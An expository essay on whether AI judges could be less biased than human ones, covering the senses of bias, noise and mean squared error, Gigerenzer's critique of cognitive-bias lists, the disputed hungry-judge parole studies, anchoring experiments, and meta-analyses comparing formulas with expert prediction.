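# What it would mean for an AI judge to be less biased than a human one

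## What people mean when they call a judge biased

An AI judge is a computer system that decides a legal dispute or gives a score or recommendation to the human who decides it. Many American courts use simple versions when they choose which defendants to release before trial, and since November 2025 a large arbitration body has offered a system that reads the case file and drafts the decision. Supporters often argue that these systems would remove human bias. "Bias" has at least four meanings in that argument, and a machine can be less biased than a human judge in one sense and more biased in another.

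### The claim and its opponents

The claim is older than today's AI. Psychologists who assess whether an offender will turn violent have long used actuarial instruments, which add up points for fixed facts about a person and convert the total into a probability. According to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, these instruments appeal because "human judgment biases are removed from the decision-making process", though the article denies that they predict better than professionals who work from a structured checklist. In the Blog of the APA's *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein says an algorithm outperformed human judges at predicting which defendants would flee or reoffend because "it is less biased, and it is not at all noisy".

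A bolder version comes from *I would rather be judged by a robot* (Inforrm, 2026), a speech from a debate at a London law conference. It is credited to the AI model Claude, "as told to" the lawyer Zoe McCallum, and argues an assigned side, so readers need not accept all of it. It is useful because it treats several different things as bias. The speaker says human judges grant parole more often after lunch, whereas "An AI judge does not get hungry." The speaker answers the objection that AIs are biased by saying that 1.6 percent of judges in England and Wales are Black and that women hold 30 percent of the senior posts. The speaker also argues that a machine that had read every case would be more consistent.

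These are three separate complaints. Hunger should not affect a parole decision (though other researchers contest the lunch study, according to a footnote to the speech). Inconsistency means that like cases come out differently. The diversity figures describe who the judges are, which on its own is not evidence of how they decide.

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, objects to machine judging on other grounds. He thinks that a machine cannot empathise, that "impression as well as moral and emotional response are important" in judging, and that people will accept defeat less readily from a machine (Scottish Legal News, *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, 2026). The last objection is a testable prediction, and the evidence for it is mixed. *In Praise of Computation* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) found people about equally divided when choosing between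 a human and an algorithm across a range of settings, though losing a lawsuit is not a typical setting.

Sumption could accept that machines are less biased and still keep all his objections, but his point about emotional response is indirectly relevant to bias. A machine without a judge's moral reaction to a defendant lacks something it needs if that reaction is part of reaching the right result, but is better off if the reaction distorts the decision. The two sides disagree about what a right decision is, and nobody can begin to measure bias until that is settled.

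The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice* (2026) reports that another senior judge, Dame Victoria Sharp, listed the potential for judicial bias among the threats from AI, along with fake evidence and invented case law.

### Two kinds of AI judge

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is an American example. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, it uses nine facts, including the defendant's age at arrest, any pending charge, past convictions and past failures to appear. It estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a hearing, to be arrested again, and to be arrested again for violence. The score for missed hearings uses four of the facts. Each is worth a fixed number of points, and the total is converted to a scale from 1 to 6. A local policy then matches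 scores to conditions of release. The judge considers the result along with everything else before making a decision.

The other kind is a language model, software that has learned from large amounts of text and can read a case file and write a reasoned verdict. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which runs private dispute resolution, sells the best-known one. The two parties submit their claims and evidence and confirm that the system has summarised them correctly. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. The AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* states that the developers trained the system on the association's past construction awards. It handles only two-party construction disputes decided on documents, without live witnesses, and both parties must opt in. Sinnott, of the law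 firm Gowling WLG, adds that only cases begun after 3 November 2025 are eligible. The parties never see the system's draft, according to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page, so they cannot tell how far the human arbitrator departed from it.

Both products therefore advise, at least formally. Language models that decide alone appear mostly in experiments, where researchers give a model a case file and record its verdict. Whether courts should go further is partly a question of consent and authority, which a finding that the machine was less biased would not settle. According to the New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026), Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, wants an early answer on which decisions humans should always make and when a person may agree to a machine's ruling.

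### Four senses of bias

Statisticians use "bias" in a narrow sense, to mean the average gap between a decider's judgments and the right answer, also called systematic error. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes a team at a shooting range whose shots all land close together, low and to one side of the bull's-eye. An observer could predict where the next shot will land, and might suspect a bent gunsight. A judge whose sentences are on average four months too long has a systematic error of +4 months, whatever the cause.

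Psychologists usually use "bias" to mean the cause of an error. A cognitive bias is a regular departure of human judgment from some norm of good reasoning. Daniel Kahneman used the word both ways in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, describing bias as an average error and also as "a psychological mechanism". Such a mechanism can distort judgments without producing an average error. Sunstein's example is what he calls Current Offense Bias, which he draws from a study of bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they treated dangerous defendants as safe when the charge was minor and safe defendants as dangerous when it was serious. In a court with the right mix of cases, these opposite mistakes would cancel out, and the judges would show no average error even though they kept misjudging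 individual defendants.

Dothan and Maučec think legal training helps with some of these habits but not all of them. Sunstein (2022) argues in *Governing by Algorithm* that algorithms do not use mental shortcuts and so can counteract or even eliminate cognitive biases. That is plausible for a points table like the PSA but much less obvious for a language model, which learned from what humans wrote. Even the speaker for the robot side conceded that early language models picked up bias that way.

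Lawyers also object when a legally irrelevant factor influences a judge, meaning a feature of the case or its setting that the law says should not affect the outcome. Sunstein reports that Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan studied defendants' mugshots and found that judges were more likely to release people who looked well-groomed and people with wider or puffier faces, even after controlling for race, skin colour and demographics. In Current Offense Bias, a judge gives the wrong weight to the current charge, which the law allows them to consider, whereas the width of a face should get no weight at all. If unkempt defendants really did miss more hearings, including grooming in a risk score would improve its predictions, but the score would still rest on something the law excludes.

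The most prominent meaning in public argument is group disparity, a difference between groups in outcomes or error rates. Algorithms can produce it too. Sunstein notes that discrimination may have shaped an algorithm's inputs or what its designers ask it to predict. People disagree about which difference matters, as the long dispute over COMPAS, an American risk score, showed. A small disparity is weak evidence that a judge is good, since a judge who is badly wrong equally often about every group has no disparity in error rates.

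### Noise, and why a machine can be more accurate and more biased

Noise is unwanted variation among judgments of the same case. Olivier Sibony, speaking to McKinsey Quarterly, stresses the word "unwanted" because if two doctors give one patient different diagnoses, at least one is wrong, whereas nobody needs film critics to agree. Kahneman and his co-authors cite a study of American asylum cases that were randomly assigned to judges. One judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another 88 percent.

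Noise is visible only across many decisions. An applicant who meets the 5 percent judge gets a reasoned refusal that may look sound on its own. People inside an institution also tend to underestimate noise. Nesterak cites an example from Kahneman's book *Noise*, in which insurance executives expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent on the same case, but the actual difference was about 55 percent.

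A judge's leniency or severity can be bias or noise, depending on whether one considers that judge alone or the whole court. A reviewer of Kahneman's book in the Los Angeles Review of Books gives it as an example of bias, which is right for a single judge, whose decisions all lean the same way. Across a court where cases are assigned by lot to lenient and severe judges, the same leanings are noise. The reviewer also classes a judge's mood and the weather as noise, but they are legally irrelevant factors too. Because one influence can fit two categories, there is good reason to say which is meant.

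Systematic error and noise add up in a simple way. Take each judgment's distance from the right answer, square it, and average the squares. The result is the mean squared error, a standard measure of inaccuracy, and it always splits into two parts:

mean squared error = (systematic error)² + variance

Variance is the average squared distance of the judgments from their own mean. To see why the formula holds, write each error as the judgment's distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the right answer. Squaring that sum gives the two terms above and a cross term, and the cross term averages to zero because distances from a mean always cancel. (Kahneman's version reads "bias squared plus noise squared"; his noise is the square root of the variance.)

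Suppose the right sentence in a case is 24 months. Three human judges give 12, 24 and 48 months. A machine, run three times, gives 36 months each time.

| | Sentences (months) | Systematic error | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges | 12, 24, 48 | +4 | 224 | 240 |
| Machine | 36, 36, 36 | +12 | 0 | 144 |

The judges average 28 months, 4 too many. Their distances from that average are 16, 4 and 20 months, whose squares average 224. Adding the square of their bias, 4², to this variance gives a mean squared error of 240. The machine is always off by 12 months, so its mean squared error is 12² = 144. The machine is more accurate by this measure, even though its statistical bias is three times as large.

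How much better the machine is depends on how we score errors and whom we compare it with, and both choices are easy to overlook. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the 48-month sentence accounts for most of the judges' total. If we score the same sentences by plain distance from 24 months, the judges miss by 12 months on average, the same as the machine. The machine is more accurate than the judge who gave 48 months, as accurate as the one who gave 12, and less accurate than the one who gave 24. It would do much worse than a panel of all three that averaged their sentences, because the average of 28 months has a squared error of only 16.

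The machine's kind of error is easy to fix. Subtracting 12 months from every sentence removes it, while no single correction would bring the three judges into line. But making that correction requires knowing that the right answer is 24 months. Kahneman and colleagues ask their readers to imagine looking at shooting targets from behind, where the bullet holes are visible but the bull's-eye is not. The scatter is just as visible from there, but the systematic error is not, so the machine's three identical sentences look perfectly accurate. A machine's consistency therefore doesn't show that it is unbiased.

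### What counts as the right answer

Every sense of bias depends on a right answer against which to compare a judgment. The formula for systematic error includes that answer explicitly. A habit of reasoning counts as a cognitive bias only if it breaks a norm meant to lead people to right answers. When a legally irrelevant factor affects a decision, the law supplies only part of the answer. If a defendant goes free with one photograph in the file and to jail with another, the two results cannot both be right, even if nobody knows which is wrong. A gap in outcomes between groups does not show bias until someone specifies what the outcomes should have been.

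Some targets are later events. The PSA's forecasts, for example, can be checked against whether released defendants come to court. But this tests only the forecasts. How much risk justifies jailing someone who has not stood trial is a choice about values.

Other targets are legally correct answers. For example, a competent lawyer with the documents can usually say whether a builder gave notice within the time the contract allowed. Collecting enough expert answers to score a machine is expensive, so developers use a substitute, such as past decisions. A system trained on past awards may learn to agree with past arbitrators even where they were wrong.

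Some cases have no agreed answer. Experienced judges who accept the same facts and the same statute may still disagree about whether an offender deserves 18 months or 30, and the law does not specify one number. The example above assumed that 24 months was correct, but in much real sentencing nobody could supply such a figure. Researchers can still measure noise in these cases, or the effect of an irrelevant fact, but they cannot compute systematic error without a correct answer to compare against. Even calling the noise "unwanted" is contentious. Kahneman observed that judges regard their own sense of justice as the proper measuring instrument, and that they were happier once American sentencing guidelines stopped binding them, although the noise came back.

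Cox (2026) argues that this uncertainty both helps and weakens the case made by supporters of machine judges, whom she calls machinists. It helps them answer the objection that machines cannot explain their decisions, because human judges in such cases cannot give the kind of explanation that critics demand of machines either. But it weakens their claim that machines decide better. That seems right, and it applies equally to bias, because we cannot show that a machine came closer to the correct decision if no one can say what that decision was.

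An AI judge does not have to be perfect before anyone uses it. Writing about public agencies in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that officials should ask, case by case, whether the human process or the digital one will work better. This care is needed because results in one setting often don't carry over to another. Success on construction disputes decided from documents is little guide to a trial that depends on whether a witness is lying, and a score that is accurate by itself may do little good, or some harm, once a judge is free to ignore it. A claim that an AI judge would be less biased therefore needs to specify whom it is being compared with, what sense of bias is meant, what target it is measured against, which cases it covers, and how the AI would be used.

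## Deciding whether a human habit of judgment is an error

To say that a machine is less biased than a human judge, we need to know how biased the judge is. Advocates of machine judging often rely on psychologists' lists of cognitive biases for this. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist and leading critic of such lists, puts Wikipedia's at about 175 entries and argues that many supposed biases are not errors. If he is right about a habit that judges have, a machine that lacks it is no less biased for that, and could judge worse.

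### How a habit gets onto the list

Researchers usually identify a bias by comparing people's answers with a norm, such as a rule of logic or probability. They give people a problem that the norm can settle, find that most people answer differently, and name the difference. The "conjunction fallacy" arose this way. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a woman called Linda in terms that made her sound like a feminist and unlike a bank teller. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and a feminist. Most people chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so by the rules of probability the second cannot be more probable than the first.

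Whether a judgment counts as an error depends on the norm used to assess it. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, points out that "probable", when used of a single person, can also mean plausible or supported by evidence. When researchers asked how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were both bank tellers and feminists, the error largely disappeared. This suggests that most people know the rule but had understood the original question differently. A lawyer might easily do the same, since much legal argument is about which account fits the evidence better.

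Some funders of this research have a stake in the result. In 1994 a federal jury in Alaska awarded $5.3 billion to fishermen and others harmed by the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Gigerenzer reports that Exxon quietly funded studies of mock juries, then used the results to argue on appeal that jurors are generally incapable of deciding punitive damages. The funding does not make the studies wrong. Exxon's argument has the same form as one common argument for machine judges, that people break a rule in an experiment and so somebody or something else should decide.

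### Three ways to find a bias that is not there

Gigerenzer uses the term "bias bias" for the tendency to see systematic error where there is only random error, or no verifiable error. He describes three ways researchers do this.

One way to wrongly call a habit of judgment an error is to judge what people know about short runs of events by a rule that holds for long ones. When asked whether several flips of a fair coin are more likely to include three heads in a row (HHH) or two heads followed by a tail (HHT), most people say HHT. Kahneman and Tversky treated this kind of answer as a mistake, because any particular three flips are equally likely to produce either string. But a person watching a coin usually sees more than three flips. Four flips can produce 16 equally likely sequences, and we can count the ones that contain each string.

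| String | Sequences of four flips that contain it | Chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | HHHH, HHHT, THHH | 3/16 |
| HHT | HHTH, HHTT, HHHT, THHT | 4/16 |

So the popular answer is correct. Each string occurs four times, but two of the HHH occurrences overlap in the same sequence, HHHH. HHT cannot overlap with itself, so each of its occurrences is in a different sequence. The gap grows with longer strings and more flips. In 20 flips, the chance of seeing HHHH at least once is about 50 percent, compared with about 75 percent for HHHT.

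This defence fails if the question is about exactly three flips. HHT is then no more likely than HHH, and anyone who thinks otherwise is wrong. Gigerenzer accepts this, and he also accepts that the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a tail becomes more likely after a run of heads, is an error.

Researchers have made the same mistake about short runs. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich and colleagues had 26 basketball players take 100 shots each and found that players were no more likely to score after three hits than after three misses. They concluded that the "hot hand", a streak of good form, was an illusion. But in a short record, a player with no hot hand should appear to do slightly worse after a streak. Suppose a player who scores half the time takes four shots. Six of the 16 possible sequences include a shot taken after two straight hits. In those six, the player scores on 100, 50, 0, 0, 100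 and 0 percent of such shots, which averages 42 percent rather than 50. Gigerenzer reports that when Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this, they found a hot hand worth about 11 percentage points in the original data. Anyone who looks for streaks in a judge's rulings has to make the same correction.

Researchers can also find a bias that isn't there by mistaking random error for systematic error. In a classic study, 39 students estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. They seemed to overestimate rare causes, such as botulism, and underestimate common ones, such as stroke. The researchers saw two biases, but random error alone produces this pattern, because imperfect estimates of extreme values tend to fall closer to the average. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean, and they can detect it by starting from the estimates and looking up the actual figures.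 When Hertwig and colleagues repeated the study and did this, the causes that people had estimated at 10 to 100 deaths a year actually killed roughly 50 to 500, so people now seemed to underestimate small risks. Gigerenzer concludes that people neither overestimated nor underestimated these risks systematically and that their errors were random. He argues that random error also explains much of the evidence for overconfidence.

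Gigerenzer's argument applies directly to bail. If judges rate safe defendants as too risky and dangerous ones as too safe, the cause could be random error rather than a particular habit of thought. The judges would still be inaccurate, but their errors would count as noise, which a consistent machine could avoid.

The third route is to treat a reasonable inference as a logical error. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Program A would save 200. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose A. When they described the same results by the number of deaths, so that 400 people would die under A, most people chose B. This became the most famous example of framing, in which equivalent descriptions lead to different choices.

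However, the descriptions of A were incomplete. "200 people will be saved" omits the other 400, and many people took it to mean that at least 200 would be saved. When later researchers added that 400 would not be saved, the framing effect disappeared in several studies. Speakers also use frames to convey information. In one experiment, when fewer patients survived without surgery than with it, 80 to 94 percent of speakers chose to describe the operation by its survival rate. A patient who is reassured by "90 percent survive" is therefore responding to real information. A judge who considers how a probation officer words a report may be doing the same.

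Experimenters can also choose questions on which a sensible inference gives the wrong answer. People asked whether New York or Rome is further south often say Rome, because warmer cities are usually further south, but the answer is New York. A test full of such questions makes people look overconfident. Gigerenzer reports that across 130 studies, this kind of overconfidence was practically absent when researchers used representative sets of questions. Experiments on judges need to be checked for the same problem, because a case written to make a habit fail cannot show how often the habit fails in court.

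### When ignoring facts improves a judgment

Gigerenzer also makes a stronger claim, that people can sometimes judge more accurately by using less information. The usual view of a heuristic is that it saves effort at some cost in accuracy. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that often there is no such cost. For a rule that someone has learned from past cases, the earlier formula for mean squared error gains a third term:

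total error = bias² + variance + irreducible error

Bias here is the gap between the true pattern and what the rule would give on average, if one learned it again and again from different samples of cases. Variance measures how much the rule would change from one sample to the next. The last term is chance in the events themselves, which no rule can remove. (Gigerenzer and Brighton call it noise, but it is not the scatter among judges discussed earlier.)

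Suppose a court wants to estimate how often people charged with an unusual offence miss their hearings. The true rate is 30 percent, but the court has records of only ten of these defendants. The rate among those ten is an unbiased but very unstable estimate, with a variance of 30 × 70 / 10 = 210 squared percentage points. The court could instead ignore the offence and use the rate for all defendants, which is 20 percent across thousands of cases. That estimate is 10 points too low, so its squared bias is 100, and its variance is close to zero. Its expected squared error is therefore less than half that of the unbiased estimate. With records of 100 people charged with the offence, however, the variance of the unbiased estimate falls to 21, and ignoring the offence becomes a mistake. The two methods have equal expected squared error at 21 cases.

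The bias-variance dilemma is that a flexible rule can follow the true pattern but also picks up accidents in the sample it was learned from. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing complexity to samples of 30 days. More complex curves fitted the sampled days better, but a fairly simple curve best predicted the other days.

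They report a similar result for rules that a person could apply without a computer. One, called take-the-best, compares two options on the most reliable clue and moves to the next clue only if there is a tie. Across 20 sets of data, it predicted new cases better on average than multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighting many factors. It used an average of 2.4 clues, compared with 7.7 for regression. Regression did better only at fitting the cases used to build it.

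Gigerenzer and Brighton hold that a way of judging is good or bad only relative to the environment in which someone uses it, a view known as ecological rationality. They do not claim that simple rules are always best. Even take-the-best did worse than a more elaborate version of itself in one of the artificial environments they built. The number of facts a judge ignores is therefore weak evidence about whether the judge is making an error or whether a machine would do better. A simple rule may be the best that one person can learn from a few hundred remembered cases, while a system trained on a million cases can make good use of a more complicated one.

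### A simple rule in London's bail courts

In a study published in 2003, Mandeep Dhami compared two models of how magistrates in two London courts decided bail. In one, magistrates weighed all the facts and added them up. In the other, they checked a few facts in a fixed order and stopped at the first that pointed toward custody or conditions. The second model described their decisions better. For one court, it predicted custody or conditions if any of just three things was true: the prosecution had opposed bail or asked for conditions, an earlier court had restricted the defendant, or the police had.

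Whether this is a bias depends on what we expect of a magistrate. If the aim is to predict who will come back to court, Dhami's comparison cannot settle the question, because she modelled the magistrates' decisions, not whether they were right. The rule might predict well, since police and prosecutors often know a good deal about a defendant. It ignores most of the file, but that is not enough to condemn it, since the Public Safety Assessment does the same and its supporters do not regard that as a bias.

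The legal objection is stronger. English law requires courts to consider matters such as the seriousness of the offence, the defendant's record and their ties to the community, but all three questions in the simple model are about what somebody else decided. These facts may still influence the decision if the prosecutor considered them before opposing bail. But if the prosecutor made a mistake, a magistrate who follows the model will repeat it, and the defendant loses the independent decision that a bail hearing is supposed to provide.

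### The hungry judges

The best-known evidence against human judges comes from parole hearings in Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and took two food breaks that divided the day into three sessions. The share of requests they granted fell from about 65 percent at the start of a session to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65 percent after a break.

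Danziger and colleagues suggested that a series of decisions tires judges, who then fall back on the easiest result and leave the prisoner where they are. Refusals did seem easier, as they took 5.2 minutes on average, against 7.4 for favourable rulings, and the written decisions were about half as long. Nearly half of the "refusals" were postponements. The researchers did not measure hunger or tiredness, so the popular name for the finding, the "hungry judge effect", goes beyond their data.

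The finding matters only if the late cases were similar to the early ones. Danziger and colleagues argued that they were. The judge chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case, and the order of cases mostly depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. The decline also remained after they controlled for the seriousness of the crime, time served, previous imprisonment and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation plan.

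Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed this in a reply the same year. They interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without lawyers usually came last in a session and were less likely to get parole. Judges might also try to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. The original team answered that the decline remained when they controlled for legal representation, but they did not report whether it was still as large, according to Glöckner's *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016).

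Glöckner's own doubts began with the size of the effect. A fall from 65 to 5 percent is a difference of 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice what psychologists conventionally call large. Yet when 23 laboratories tested whether mental effort depletes people's self-control, they found an effect of 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* argues more bluntly that psychologists should dismiss the finding because no psychological mechanism could produce an effect this large. That goes too far. The size is a good reason to doubt that tiredness explains the whole decline, but tiredness could still explain part of it.

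Glöckner then showed how the pattern could arise without any bias. He simulated a judge who decides every case correctly, hears cases in random order and has a rough time limit for each session. When the next case looks likely to run over the limit, she takes her break first. Because favourable rulings take longer, they are the ones she tends to put off. With five minutes left, only 12 percent of the favourable cases would fit, against 46 percent of the unfavourable ones. Favourable rulings made up 36 percent of the total, so among the cases she could still hear, their share would be:

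(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13 percent

She then hears the postponed long cases first in the next session, which raises the share of favourable rulings at its start. The simulated decline was about as steep as the real one.

The weak point is that this judge must guess which cases will be long, perhaps from the thickness of the file or the presence of a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues say the judges had no such details in advance. When Glöckner simulated a judge with no foresight, the decline disappeared. A decline returned when he let each ruling depend slightly on the one before and, as Danziger and colleagues had done, dropped the last 5 percent of cases.

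New data have since made the effect look smaller but harder to dismiss. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes two of the original researchers, analyses 804 further parole rulings from the same setting. Approval fell from about 60 percent to about 30 percent over a session, roughly half the original decline. Prisoners who came later were again less likely to have a lawyer, but the decline remained when the team compared only prisoners with the same representation. Early and late cases were similar on the 11 other measures the team checked. The team also tested Glöckner's explanation. Late cases were not noticeably shorter than early ones, and the decline persisted, though more weakly, when the team left out the first three or the last three cases of each session.

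The two papers give different accounts of how the order was set. In 2011 the researchers said it depended, with rare exceptions, on when the lawyers arrived. In 2025 they cited officials who said the prison service set it at random, with some changes when vans or lawyers were late. Since only about 40 percent of the prisoners in the newer data had a lawyer, the earlier account could not have covered most of them. The case for the effect depends heavily on how the order was set, though this discrepancy doesn't overturn the result.

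Meier and colleagues also found that prisoners heard later in a session were more likely to return to prison, by about one percentage point for each place in the queue. They think this is because judges refused more of these prisoners, and early release makes people less likely to reoffend. If so, the judges' habit did harm. But the result would look the same if the prisoners heard later were already riskier in ways the files did not record, in which case the judges were partly right to refuse them. The researchers calculate that these hidden differences would have to be more than three times as strong as the measured ones to explain away their results. That makes their explanation more likely, but it is weaker evidence than knowing the order was random.

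On this evidence, a prisoner's place in the queue probably did affect the chance of parole in these hearings, but by much less than the famous figures suggest, and nobody has shown that hunger was the cause. We also can't assume the same of other courts. Meier and colleagues mention a study that found the opposite pattern, with asylum judges less likely to approve the applicants they heard earlier. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, points out that writers on AI and law often use the hungry judges to answer worries about bias in automated systems and to argue for adopting them. The debater's argument that an AI judge does not get hungry is an example, but this is a benefit only to the extent that hunger was affecting the rulings.

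### Sentencing with dice

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift an estimate toward a number they have just considered. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested it on German legal professionals in experiments published in 2006. Participants read about a shoplifting case, then threw a pair of dice loaded to total either 3 or 9. They considered that total as a possible sentence in months before giving their own. Those who threw a 9 gave sentences of about eight months on average, and those who threw a 3 gave about five.

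A judge who gives a longer sentence after a prosecutor asks for one may be anchoring, but may also be learning something, since prosecutors know about similar cases and have reasons for their requests. The dice rule out this second explanation because a throw gives no information about the crime. No theory of good judgment, including Gigerenzer's, justifies taking the throw into account, and the law doesn't allow it.

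We cannot learn from the experiment how much anchoring distorts real sentences. The participants decided a case on paper, with no defendant in front of them, and got a number by throwing dice. In court, judges get numbers from prosecutors, defence lawyers, guidelines and past cases, and these are meant to be informative. It is harder to find out whether judges give those numbers too much weight, because that requires some idea of the right sentence.

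### What a habit has to do to count as an error

Kahneman and Tversky replied to Gigerenzer's criticisms in 1996. By Gigerenzer's own account, they defended their norms, accused him of "normative agnosticism" and continued to insist that the fault was in people's minds. The charge of agnosticism has some force in a courtroom. Gigerenzer argues, among other things, that researchers should not impose a norm for single events on everyone, because many distinguished statisticians apply probability only to repeated events. But a judge has to estimate how likely this defendant is to miss this hearing, and if no norm applied to that estimate, we could not call it good or bad.

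Ecological rationality also needs a standard, because we can't say that a heuristic works in its environment without saying what it is supposed to achieve. For Gigerenzer and Brighton, the aim is to predict new cases correctly, which is a natural choice when the question is which of two cities is larger. The choice is less simple for a magistrate. Suppose magistrates hear about their mistakes when someone they released commits a crime, but never find out that someone they locked up would have behaved. Following the prosecution then suits the magistrate well, because it avoids the mistakes that attract blame, but it may be very bad for defendants.

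For the same reason, Gigerenzer's evidence that biases do little harm is weak when it comes to judges. He and two colleagues looked for studies in which breaking rules of logic harmed people. More than 100 studies had reported people with circular preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In theory, a trader could take money from such people indefinitely, but none of the studies showed this happening. The search also found little or no sign of lower income, worse health or less happiness. Gigerenzer grants that a lack of evidence for harm does not prove that there is none. More importantly, the search mainly covered harm to the person with the habit, whereas a judge's mistake can send someone else to prison.

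A real error may also be easier to correct than lists of biases imply. Suppose 10 people in 100 have a disease, and a test correctly detects 9 of them but also gives a positive result for 9 of the other 90. Half of those who test positive have the disease. Most people get this wrong when the facts are given as probabilities, but find it much easier when they are given as numbers of people, as here. After a two-hour course on converting probabilities into numbers of people, students got 90 percent of answers right, up from 10 percent, and they did as well three months later. Lawyers face similar problems with forensic tests. If training works as well for judges, the fair comparison is between an AI judge and a trained human one.

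A habit of judgment counts against human judges if it makes their results worse on the cases they actually decide, or if it gives weight to a factor the law forbids them to consider, even one that predicts well. Otherwise, the habit merely differs from how somebody believes judges should think.

The two parts of the test need different evidence. To show that a habit worsens results, researchers need a target, such as whether defendants came to court, and a fair sample of real cases. Current Offense Bias is a candidate because it comes from a study of real bail decisions. The London magistrates' three questions may qualify, depending on how well they predict. For a forbidden factor, researchers need only show that it changed the decision. Race is the clearest example. Sympathy for one side, which has swayed federal judges in experiments, is also a forbidden factor where the law makes it irrelevant.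 So is a prisoner's place in the queue, which means that even the smaller effect in the newer Israeli data is a fair criticism of those judges if it is real. Most people's answer about HHH and HHT would count as an error only if someone found judges relying on it in a case where it was wrong.

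## Comparing the accuracy of formulas and experts

Judges make errors, but a machine could make as many or more. To test whether formulas are more accurate than experts, researchers have both predict the same events and count which is right more often. They have done this for nearly a century, mostly with formulas simple enough to work out by hand. The results are the best evidence that a machine could be more accurate than a judge, though they cover only part of what judges do.

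### Setting up a fair contest

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men on parole in Illinois. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age, crime and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable facts offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

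Prison psychiatrists also made predictions, and accounts of their accuracy differ slightly. In Recht's figures, the count was correct for 86 percent of the men it predicted would succeed and 51 percent of those it predicted would fail. The corresponding figures were 85 and 30 percent for one psychiatrist and 80 and 51 percent for another. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly more accurate than the count on successes and much less accurate on failures. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, which makes the comparison difficult because anyone who can skip the hard cases will appear more accurate.

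In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl explained how to compare formulas and experts fairly. He separated the facts used to make a prediction from the way they are combined. Mechanical prediction combines them by a fixed rule, so the same facts always give the same answer. In clinical judgment, a person combines them in their head, whether or not that person works in a clinic. A fair test keeps the people, information and outcome the same and varies only the method of combination.

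Researchers often gave the experts more information than the formula. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted students' grades from an aptitude test and their high school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. They predicted women's grades only as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well. Grove and Meehl accept such studies because the unfairness favours the experts, so it cannot explain why the formula won.

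By 1954, Meehl had found about 20 comparisons of formulas and experts. According to Grove and Meehl's later count, the formula did at least as well as the experts in every one.

### What the larger reviews found

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the best-known meta-analysis comparing formulas with experts, combined the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and experts were substantially better in 6 to 16 percent.

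In an early summary of the research, Grove and Meehl counted one method as substantially more accurate only if the gap was about as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. The formula was substantially more accurate in 64 studies and the experts in 8, while the other 64 were close to a tie. Grove and Meehl argue that ties should count for the formula because it costs less. That is a reasonable way to choose a procedure, but the ties, which made up nearly half the studies, are not evidence that the formula is more accurate.

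In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 67 studies of mental health practitioners, which yielded 92 effects. Statistical methods were 13 percent more accurate than the practitioners in the strictest set, which contained 48 effects. Recht reports that 52 percent of that set favoured statistics, 38 percent showed similar performance and 10 percent favoured the practitioners. The two reviews probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be.

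*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) covers 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. It measures accuracy by the correlation between prediction and outcome, which is 0 when a prediction is useless and 1 when it is perfect.

| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
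| Promotion | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
| Student grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic results | .47 | .46 |

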